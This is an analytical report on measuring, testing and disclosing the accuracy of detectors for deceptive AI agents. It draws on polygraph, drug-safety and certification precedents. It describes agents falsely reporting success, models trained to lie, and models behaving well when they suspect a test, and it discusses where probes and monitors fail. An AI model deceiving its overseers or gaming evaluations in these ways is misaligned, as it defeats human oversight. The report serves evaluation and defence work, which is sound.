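share of alarms that are correct = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line counts the correct alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms, both as a fraction of the cases tested.

Suppose a company runs a detector over one million transcripts from its AI agents, and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. The detector flags 73.2% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. The first rate is the corrected figure for an activation probe on role-play cases. The detector would then flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts would be deceptive, so a reviewer would open about 137 honest ones for every deceptive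 one.

If 1 in 10 transcripts is deceptive, the same detector raises 73,200 correct alarms and 9,000 false ones, so about 89% of its alarms are correct.

| Base rate | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Deceptive transcripts missed | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 73,200 | 26,800 | 9,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 50 | 14,640 | 5,360 | 9,800 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 732 | 268 | 9,990 | 7% |
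| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 27 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

These base rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how often agents deceive in ordinary work. The rate in the second row is close to Transluce's finding that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of coding sessions, although a probe's 73.2% detection rate might not hold for that behaviour.

In the last row, catching every lie would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.7% to 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the detector could flag only about one in 13,700 honest transcripts.

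The false alarm rate may also differ in the buyer's system. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on replies to a public collection of ordinary requests, which may not resemble a bank's agent transcripts. If the rate were 2%, the bank would get about 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A regulator should therefore ask for a false alarm rate measured on the kind of work the buyer does.

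### When a pass serves as a certificate

A certificate relies on the cases the detector passes. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being deceptive before any test, and a certifier gives it a single pass or fail at the rates above. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are deceptive and 9,500 are honest. The detector passes 134 of the deceptive models and 9,405 of the honest ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 1.4% chance of being deceptive, down from 5%.

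That reduction is worth having, but it depends on the detector working on the kind of deception in question. If the detector performs at chance on that kind, it flags only 1% of the deceptive models, the same rate as for honest ones. It then passes 495 deceptive models and 9,405 honest ones, so a certified model still has a 5% chance of being deceptive.

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions came close to this second case when tested on models trained to lie. If its false alarm rate was 1%, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 would imply a detection rate of 5%, and a pass would lower the chance of deception from 5% to 4.8%.

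Buyers rarely know which kind of deception to expect. If half the deceptive models lied in ways the detector catches 73.2% of the time, and the other half in ways it catches no better than chance, a pass would lower the probability that a model is deceptive to about 3.2%.

The 5% is also an illustration. If the starting chance of deception were 50%, a pass at the original rates would leave a 21% chance, and if it were 1%, a pass would leave about 0.3%. A certifier that advertises a probability that its certified models are honest has therefore assumed a starting chance, and a regulator should ask where it came from. The certifier could more safely publish its two error rates and the kinds of deception it tested.

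The National Research Council found that federal security officials widely believed that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. In its example, one in 1,000 employees tested is a spy, compared with one in 1,245 of those who pass at the high threshold. The Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, could have taken three such tests and probably still have done considerable damage before being caught.

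### How many cases a clean result needs

Some sellers may report that their detector missed no lies in testing. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent lies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper 95% bound on the miss rate. A detector that caught all 30 lies in a test could still miss up to about 10% of such lies. With 300 lies and no misses, the bound is about 1%.

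The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a detector flags fewer than one honest transcript in 13,700, the seller would need to run it on about 41,000 independent honest transcripts without a false alarm.

Drug companies face this problem when a side effect has not appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, says that regulators require the 3/*n* rule in this case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The same question applies to a report of no deception in an AI model, because a tester with a poor detector will find little deception however many tasks the model performs.

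In its guideline on product information for medicines, the European Commission tells companies not to claim that a specific side effect is absent, or to use general phrases such as "well tolerated". A regulator could likewise tell sellers not to claim "no deception found". A seller could instead report, for example, that testers found no deceptive acts in 300 independent tasks. That result would put the rate of deceptive acts the testers would have recognised below about 1% under those conditions.

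Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and argues that a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, can still be strong evidence. Kaur's example is a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench. If the two possible rates of harmful output are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.3.

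For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that if a dangerous behaviour is that rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and look for other kinds of evidence. Such a rate still matters for a busy agent, which could misbehave 14 times in a million tasks.

A more revealing test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Kaur gives the example of a skilled attack that would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. Resisting one such attack is as much evidence of safety as passing roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts, assuming that an unsafe model would fail one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model one in 2,000.

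### Many transcripts from one model

The 3/*n* rule requires independent cases, and transcripts from one model are usually not independent. They come from the same weights, so a detector that catches one of the model's lies is more likely to catch the next. Some of Llama's lies in Liars' Bench were identical, so a judge that read only the answers would probably give the same verdict on all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated results counts as a single observation.

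Most groups fall between that extreme and full independence. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group, usually between 0 and 1. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

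The loss can be much greater when a tester takes many transcripts from a few models. Suppose a detector catches all 3,000 lies in a test, 300 from each of ten models, and the correlation between results from the same model is 0.2. The design effect is about 61, so the lies provide only as much information as about 49 independent cases. The upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 6%, not the 0.1% found by treating every lie as independent. The 0.2 is an assumption. The seller could not estimate it from this test, because with no misses the results don't show how much models differ.

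If all 3,000 lies came from one model, the test might still be useful to a buyer of that model, provided the tasks were varied. But for a claim about "any agent", the seller would have a sample of one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a similar problem with ranking models. It notes that standard corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 models, a statistical test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Even the UK AI Security Institute's careful study had only 13 trained models.

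If a model decides to behave well whenever it suspects a test, thousands of clean transcripts may all result from that one decision. Kaur points out that this limits how much a tester can learn from the transcripts, however many there are.

### Headline figures that mislead

A seller can mislead buyers with a figure that is correct for its test. One common cause is a balanced test set, in which half the cases are lies. Researchers use such sets because they need enough lies to measure the detection rate. With the rates used above, nearly 99% of alarms on a balanced set would be correct, but only 0.7% would be correct for a customer with 1 deceptive transcript in 10,000.

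Overall accuracy also changes with the base rate of lying. The National Research Council calculated it for three polygraph thresholds, which caught 80%, 50% and 20% of liars. When half the people tested were lying, accuracy was 82%, 73% and 60%. When 1 in 1,000 was lying, it was 84%, 97% and 99.5%. The threshold that caught only 20% of liars was the least accurate in the first population and the most accurate in the second.

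Another cause is choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a seller tests its detector on 100 honest answers, sets the threshold just above the highest score, and truthfully reports no false alarms. A new honest answer of the same kind still has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all 100, so the buyer should expect nearly 10,000 false alarms in a million honest transcripts. The seller can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and measuring the error rates on another.

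An average can also hide a failure. Suppose a test contains 900 lies that models were instructed to tell and 100 that models were trained to tell. A detector that catches 95% of the instructed lies and 5% of the trained ones has an overall detection rate of 86%, but it would miss almost all the lies for a buyer worried about trained ones. Results also vary between models. On instructed lies, the transcript judge that Cooney and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on Kimi K2.5 and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B. Sellers should report results for each kind of lie and each model, with the number of cases, so that buyers can find the results closest to their own situation.

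Leaving out the hard cases has a similar effect. The National Research Council reported that in nine sets of tests from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, examiners declined to give a verdict in none to half of the cases. An examiner can appear very accurate by often calling hard cases inconclusive and then excluding them. The same could happen with an AI detector that returns "uncertain", so a regulator should ask how often it does so and whether the seller counted those cases in the accuracy figure.

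### A cheap filter followed by human review

Sellers can make a good argument that a detector is useful even if most of its alarms are false, because a person will check them. In the example with 100 deceptive transcripts in a million, the detector reduces the number to check to about 10,000 and raises the proportion that are deceptive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 138. At five minutes each, one person could read the flagged transcripts in about 21 working weeks, compared with about 40 years for the full million.

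Medicine uses the same approach. Doctors screen for breast cancer with mammograms, then use biopsies to find out which of the flagged patients have it. When cancer is rare, most positive mammograms are false alarms. The National Research Council explains that the approach works because biopsies are more accurate than mammograms. The Council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

AI companies are better able to detect deception when it leaves a record. A reviewer can check the log if an agent says it ran a test, but may have nothing to check if the agent denies having a hidden goal, and reading the transcript more carefully may not help.

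A second automated detector can reduce the work if it makes different mistakes from the first. One that caught 90% of the deceptive transcripts it received and flagged 1% of the honest ones would leave about 66 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 40% of the remaining alarms would be correct. That calculation assumes the two detectors' errors are independent, but two transcript judges built on similar models may make errors in response to the same sentences.

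Reviewers can also make a filter look better than it is. At the Energy Department, 85 of the first 2,000 people screened showed signs of deception on the polygraph, and all 85 then admitted to a minor security lapse. Some officials took this as evidence that the programme was highly accurate. The National Research Council replied that almost everyone with a security clearance had reportedly committed such a lapse, so questioning people who had passed might have produced just as many admissions. Similarly, a reviewer who expects to find something wrong in a flagged transcript may well find it. Companies can guard against this by mixing in unflagged transcripts without telling the reviewer which they are.

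Such a sample would probably not reveal how much deception the detector missed. In the example, 27 deceptive transcripts remain among the about 990,000 that the detector cleared, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 110,000 cleared transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one. A company can find out with less work by planting known deceptive transcripts and counting how many the detector flags, although this measures only the kinds of deception the company thought to plant.

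The case for human review is therefore strongest for a monitor whose alarms lead only to a closer look. It is weaker for a product that automatically blocks an agent, since each false alarm interrupts honest work before anyone has checked the alarm. Human review does not help a certificate based on a pass, because nobody reviews the models that the detector wrongly clears.

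## Who should test the detectors

Most published error rates for AI deception detectors come from the companies that sell them or from researchers testing their own methods. A regulator that wants better figures can have a detector tested by its seller, by a private certifier, by an accredited laboratory against a public standard, or by a government body. All four arrangements are already in use, though mostly for other products.

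### Self-testing and private certification

American carmakers test their own cars against federal safety standards, certify that they comply and start selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, later buys and tests some of the cars, and can order a recall. This system is quick and costs the public little. It works because the standards specify how to crash the car and what to measure, so the agency can repeat the test.

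Sellers of deception detectors test their own products without a common standard. Apollo Research found that its Watcher monitor caught 93% of severe failures in a test where Apollo planted the failures and defined severity itself. The figure may be right, but an outsider would need Apollo's records to check it.

The main private scheme in this market is AIUC-1, which certifies AI agents rather than detectors. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC, the company behind the scheme, wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Outside auditors collect evidence and write the reports. BSI, for example, audits a company's policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC tests the agent itself, though a buyer who sees BSI's name might assume that BSI did.

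AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas auditors for ISO 42001, an international standard on managing AI, answer to accreditation bodies outside the scheme. The company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its auditor and which agent to submit, and the standard does not define "AI agent".

Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This gives them a real incentive to be careful, but only about harm that leads to a claim. A lie that nobody notices costs the insurer nothing, so the safeguard would be weaker in a similar scheme for deception detectors than in one for, say, leaked customer data.

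### Accredited laboratories

The United States and Canada have used accredited laboratories since 1995 to test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the requirements. A manufacturer pays a private laboratory to test its module, and government staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. US federal agencies must use certified modules to protect sensitive information.

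The manufacturer still pays the tester, but it cannot choose the test, and a careless laboratory risks its accreditation. The main weakness is delay, since manufacturers have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate. Each certificate covers only the exact version tested, so if a manufacturer then fixes a security flaw, its customers may have to choose between a certified module with the flaw and a corrected one without a certificate. Sellers of deception detectors would face this problem often, because AI developers release new models every few months.

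### Two tests run by the US government

NIST has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017, in what it now calls the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send NIST compiled programs, so NIST doesn't need to see the source code. NIST runs the programs on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen, including visa photographs and police mugshots. NIST already knows which photographs show the same person. It compares the programs at a fixed rate of false matches and publishes each developer's name with how often its program misses a true match.

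Entry is free and voluntary. NIST accepts a new program from each developer only every few months, which makes it harder to improve a score by trial and error. NIST doesn't set a pass mark or approve products, but the FTC used its results to challenge IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate on the market. NIST can also investigate questions that sellers might prefer to avoid. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms for differences between demographic groups and found that false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

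The public pays for this testing, and the results have limits. A developer could submit a better program than the one it sells, and a program that does well on stored photographs may do worse on images from a badly placed shop camera.

Breath alcohol testers go through a stricter process. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes specifications and a list of devices that meet them. A manufacturer submits a device, and a government laboratory tests it with air containing known concentrations of alcohol. The laboratory also checks whether the device still works after vibration and at different temperatures, and whether it registers acetone, which some people have on their breath, as alcohol. Employers who must test lorry drivers and other transport workers may use only listed devices.

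The list covers models of device but doesn't cover how police forces maintain them. The New York Times reported in 2019 that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year, largely because of human error and weak official oversight. A government-approved deception detector could similarly fail if a customer changed the threshold or connected it to a model nobody had tested.

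Both government tests have ground truth that hardly anyone disputes. NIST has identity records for the people in its photographs, and the breath laboratory knows the alcohol concentration of its samples because it mixes them itself. No laboratory can yet produce an example of an AI system lying and be as confident that the example is labeled correctly.

### Public tests of AI honesty tools

No government body tests commercial deception detectors in this way, but some of the materials exist. The UK AI Security Institute has released test sets from its study of models trained to lie. These public sets are useful for research but unsuitable for an official test, because a seller could train its detector on them.

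The closest thing to an official test of detectors so far was Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026. Cadenza Labs, a research group, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that gives researchers access to the internals of large models. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded it, and the prizes totalled $50,000. According to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that entered, 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector.

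The teams had to detect lies by models from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with between 27 billion and 120 billion parameters. The organisers had trained some versions to lie in particular styles. One told a user that Somalia was a delicious type of pasta. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the subject model and consult a small transcript judge. In the other, they could also use the subject model's activations. The organisers ran the detectors without internet access, allowed 30 minutes for each set of 400 transcripts, and ranked the teams on two validation sets during the month. They planned to use a hidden test set for the final ranking.

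EleutherAI led for most of the contest. On the last day a team called SAIN Groningen overtook it, with an AUROC of about 0.97 using activations and 0.95 without them. These scores are high, but one of the two validation sets was much easier than the other. The organisers' baseline, a simple transcript judge, averaged 0.96 on the easier set and scored between 0.53 and 0.61, close to chance, on the harder one. A seller that tested only on the easier set could advertise an excellent score even if its detector did no better than the baseline.

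Two of the group's detectors near the top of the rankings could score within a few thousandths of each other yet behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. The group therefore assembled its own collection of 28 kinds of test, with 6,168 cases. After the contest, it ran five activation probes on a range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but ranked lies as more honest than true answers on at least one other.

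Transcript judges did much better, but EleutherAI found a reason to be cautious about them too. It took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model could answer and 60 that it could not, and paired every question with the same reply, that the model did not know the answer. Only the replies to the first 60 were lies. Three judges reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although the replies were identical. The judges apparently used their own ability to answer a question to guess whether the Gemma model could answer it. This is reasonable for trivia, since models learn from much of the same text, but it would help less when the tested model has information the judge lacks, such as what it did in a customer's files.

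In the first week, one team scored far above everyone else, and the organisers later disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. That was fair in a contest, but a customer might be willing to pay for the stronger judge. Official testers should therefore report what each detector costs to run and let customers decide.

### The terms on which developers admit evaluators

Developers of the largest AI models also build detectors for their own use, such as monitors that look for deception in an agent's reasoning. Outsiders can test these only if the developer gives them access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need access early, because testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose during development.

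On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit METR. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

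METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

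OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | Type | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Company | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Goodfire | Company | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and possibly its monitors |
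| Transluce | Nonprofit | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of scores |

OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI must approve each person. They can read the models' raw reasoning and ask for more access, and they will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report and can also hear complaints.

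Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

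Critics told NPR that this fell well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

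*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the problem is a detector's error rate, publishing only the improved figure would be misleading, because the earlier figure shows how well the company's own testing worked.

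### Testers that also have something to sell

Apollo Research, which sells a monitor called Watcher, will assess whether OpenAI's own monitors would catch a model working against the company. A harsh report could help Apollo sell Watcher, and a mild one could help it keep a valuable relationship with OpenAI. There is no evidence that either incentive has influenced Apollo's work, but readers of the report should know about both.

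Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and said it would be hard to meet demand for its testing as a nonprofit. Its product team is separate from its researchers, and philanthropy still pays for some of the research. One of the three board seats belongs to a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. These safeguards are useful, but the other two directors can outvote the mission director, and the product team's revenue still supports the same company.

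Goodfire's position is more awkward because it will use its own commercial platform to study OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Contract work can make models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent test.

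OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. These rules can cover an assessor who takes a job at OpenAI, but a company's continuing product sales need a separate rule.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, sells safety testing and publishes rankings of how well AI models resist attack. These public comparisons are valuable, but the developers it ranks are also potential customers. The rankings would be more credible if Gray Swan stated beside each result whether the developer had paid it for anything.

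Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, whereas a bank could not revoke its government supervisor's access.

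The best argument for tolerating some of these conflicts of interest is that few people know how to test detectors. Apollo has helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and it has studied how models behave when they suspect a test. A rule that excluded everyone with commercial or personal ties to the industry would leave a regulator with testers who had no experience with deceptive models. The argument will weaken as more people learn the methods, so any exemption should have an end date.

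Testing can also be funded by someone other than the company under test. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which suggests that independent testing is expensive but that donors will pay for it on a large scale. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

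### The Illinois audit duty

All of these arrangements are voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any American state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It applies to developers rather than to companies that sell detectors, but an auditor may well have to decide how much to trust a developer's own monitors.

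Who can test the detectors will depend largely on who counts as independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial auditing offers a more detailed model. Companies pay their own auditors, but since 2002 American law has barred auditors of listed companies from selling those companies most kinds of consulting, and has required the lead partner to change every five years. Under an equivalent rule, Apollo Research could not both assess a developer and sell it Watcher.

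### The case for and against approval before sale

A stricter regulator could bar companies from selling a deception detector until it had passed an official test. The main argument is that customers cannot easily tell when a detector is bad. Enforcement after the sale is also slow, as the Workado case showed. Requiring approval before sale would have stopped that company's 98% claim before anyone relied on it. It would also help honest sellers, who currently compete with companies that quote better figures from easier tests.

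The main argument against approval is that no agreed test exists. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on existing tests has learned to game them. Cotra still thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role.

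An official test based on a weak method can do harm for years. In 2006 NIST included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in a public standard for encryption. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, and until then manufacturers could put it in certified products.

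Something similar could easily have happened with deception detectors. A regulator writing an approval test in early 2025 would probably have used lies that models were instructed to tell, since researchers had little else. Activation probes would have done well. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute's study found that two such detectors performed at or near chance on models trained to lie. By then, companies might have built their products around the official test, and the regulator would have assured customers that the probes worked.

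Approval would also be hardest on small companies, which might have a better method but not enough money to wait a year for a certificate. Setting a pass mark would be difficult too. A detector that catches 30% of lies with very few false alarms might be useful as an extra check, but it would probably fail any pass mark a legislature chose.

For now, the objections to approval outweigh the case for it, but they do not apply to testing. NIST publishes test results without approving anything, and a government could do the same for deception detectors and even require sellers to take part. If the test proved weak, the government could replace it without withdrawing licences, and a seller with a poor result could still explain why its product was useful. The breath tester model would become more attractive if researchers agreed on how to produce a genuine lie and how to measure whether a detector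 had caught it.

### What a test body would need

The test cases would have to be secret. In Aletheia's Quest, teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes for most of the month, which let them improve their scores by trial and error without understanding why. A test body should accept entries far less often, as NIST does, and should retire cases once sellers might have learned them. It would also have to protect the cases from theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

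The tests would have to vary the kind of deception as well as its subject. EleutherAI noted that the contest relied heavily on false statements that a judge could check against its own knowledge. An agent can also mislead without writing anything false, by leaving something out of a long report. Such omissions are harder for researchers to label, but they resemble what a company using agents would most want to know about. The test body would also need lies about facts that the judge could not know. It would need honest mistakes and role-play too, to find out whether a detector could distinguish them from lies.

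The test body would also need many more honest transcripts than a contest does. If half of a 400-transcript set is honest and a detector raises no false alarms, the 3/*n* rule shows only that its false alarm rate is probably below 1.5%. With tens of thousands of honest transcripts, the test body could report every detector's detection rate at the same low false alarm rate. It should also publish the score of a simple transcript judge on the same cases, so that buyers can see whether an expensive product does better. Aletheia's Quest made a similar comparison, awarding its main prizes only to detectors that beat four basic methods.

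Access to models would be harder to arrange, because testing a probe on a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. The test body could start with models whose weights are public and state that its results apply only to them. For closed models, it would need an agreement like those the embedded assessors have, preferably one the developer could not end after a bad result.

Each result should list the detector's version, its threshold and the subject model. For years, the federal list of breath testers put an asterisk beside devices that had met only the older specification, so buyers could see which test each had passed. A deception detector's result can go out of date even if the seller changes nothing, because a developer may retrain the subject model. Repeating the whole test after every update would be too expensive, but the test body could run a smaller set of unused cases each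 time. With 300 independent lies, it could detect a large fall in performance. If it found one, it could withdraw the old figure until the seller entered the full test again.

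## What sellers should have to disclose

No government tests AI deception detectors yet, so buyers depend on what sellers tell them. A seller can publish one flattering figure without explaining where it came from. A regulator could require every seller to fill in the same short sheet about its tests and their results, without setting a pass mark or requiring approval. Medical journals and European AI law offer models for this. New York City has tried a similar rule for hiring software, and it worked poorly, but a better design could avoid some of the problems.

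### How medicine and EU law handle accuracy figures

Medical researchers have a similar reporting problem when they measure how well a blood test or a scan detects a disease. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist for papers on such studies. The 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers must describe the test and the "reference standard", which is the best available method of establishing who has the disease. They must give the threshold for a positive result and state whether they chose it before seeing the data. They must also report whether the people reading the test already knew who was ill, what happened to inconclusive results, how uncertain the figures are and who funded the study.

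STARD also recommends a diagram that accounts for every patient from recruitment to final result. If sellers of deception detectors had to provide one, a seller who started with 5,000 transcripts and discarded 2,000 as too ambiguous to label would have to show that, and readers would see that the test had left out the hard cases.

The STARD checklist sets no minimum accuracy and relies on journal editors for enforcement. It has modestly improved reporting. Daniël Korevaar and colleagues found that papers in leading journals reported an average of about 12 of the original 25 items in 2000, before the checklist existed, and about 15 in 2012.

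The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on sellers of high-risk systems. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and *Article 15*, an official European Commission guide to the provision, explains that sellers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* adds that this must be the accuracy the seller has tested "and which can be expected". That wording is useful because it covers performance in actual use as well as in the laboratory.

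The EU AI Act does not specify which accuracy metric to use or what level of accuracy is appropriate. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank's paper, identifies as a central challenge that the same provisions apply to very different technologies. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published non-binding advice for sellers to use until a European standard on accuracy is ready. A tool that only tests AI models is not on the Act's high-risk list, so a regulator would have to use the Act as a model rather than apply it directly.

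### A sheet for a deception detector

Suppose Plumbline, the invented company in the draft consent order, has since paid for a better test of its transcript judge. Its sheet could read as follows, though a real one would name the models.

| Item | Plumbline's entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of deception | The agent makes a false report about its own work when its log shows that it had the correct information |
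| Subject models tested | Models A, B and C, September 2026 versions, working as coding agents |
| Kinds of lie | Tested: false test results, unfinished work reported as complete, denials of having deleted files. Not tested: omissions from long reports, denials of hidden goals, any language but English |
| Ground truth | Two reviewers compared each report with the log without seeing the judge's score. They disagreed on 6% of reports, which a third reviewer decided |
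| Error rates at the threshold customers use | Flagged 246 of 300 deceptive reports (82%) and 60 of 12,000 honest ones (0.5%). By kind of lie: false test results 114 of 120, unfinished work 96 of 120, denied deletions 36 of 60 |
| Uncertainty (95% intervals) | Detection rate 77% to 86%, false alarm rate 0.4% to 0.6%, for these models on similar work. Three models are too few to give a range for others |
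| Who ran the test and who paid | An outside laboratory designed and ran it for a fixed fee from Plumbline, which could not edit the results. An earlier test, in May 2026, found a detection rate of 64% |
| Known failures | Misses most deletions that an agent carries out through a script. Sometimes flags honest reports in which an agent corrects itself. Gave no verdict on 150 very long reports, which the rates above count as cleared |
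| Changes that void these results | A new version of the judge or the subject model, a different threshold, or work other than coding |

The definition comes first because every other entry depends on it. Plumbline chose a narrow definition that reviewers can apply by checking a log, without establishing what the model believed. A buyer can see at once that the 82% figure does not measure scheming. Texas required Pieces Technologies to either provide a similar explanation or undergo an audit.

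The list of models matters because a detector's results vary so much from one model to another. In the next row, the kinds of lie Plumbline did not test are more informative than the ones it did, since sellers will advertise their successes anyway. "Not tested" should be an acceptable entry. A small company could then file a sheet without paying for tests it can't afford, and its customers would know which tests had not been done.

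To establish ground truth, the reviewers labeled the reports without seeing the judge's scores, so the scores could not influence the labels. The reviewers' rate of disagreement also helps a buyer compare products. If two reviewers disagree on 6% of reports, a difference of one or two percentage points between detectors means little.

The sheet gives error rates as counts because a percentage can hide a small sample or a bad result within a good average. Plumbline caught 95% of false test results but only 60% of denied deletions. The test included 60 of those denials, so the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from about 47% to 71%. The rates must be measured at the threshold customers use. A buyer can then combine these rates with an estimate of how often its own agents deceive to predict what share of alarms will be correct.

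The sheet has to mention the earlier test because a seller could otherwise commission five tests and publish only the best. Plumbline may have improved its judge since May, or the second test may have been easier, and a buyer who knows about both results can ask which happened. Under STARD, researchers report a study's registration number so that readers can look up what they planned to do. A regulator could likewise require sellers to register each test before running it, so that buyers could notice a missing result.

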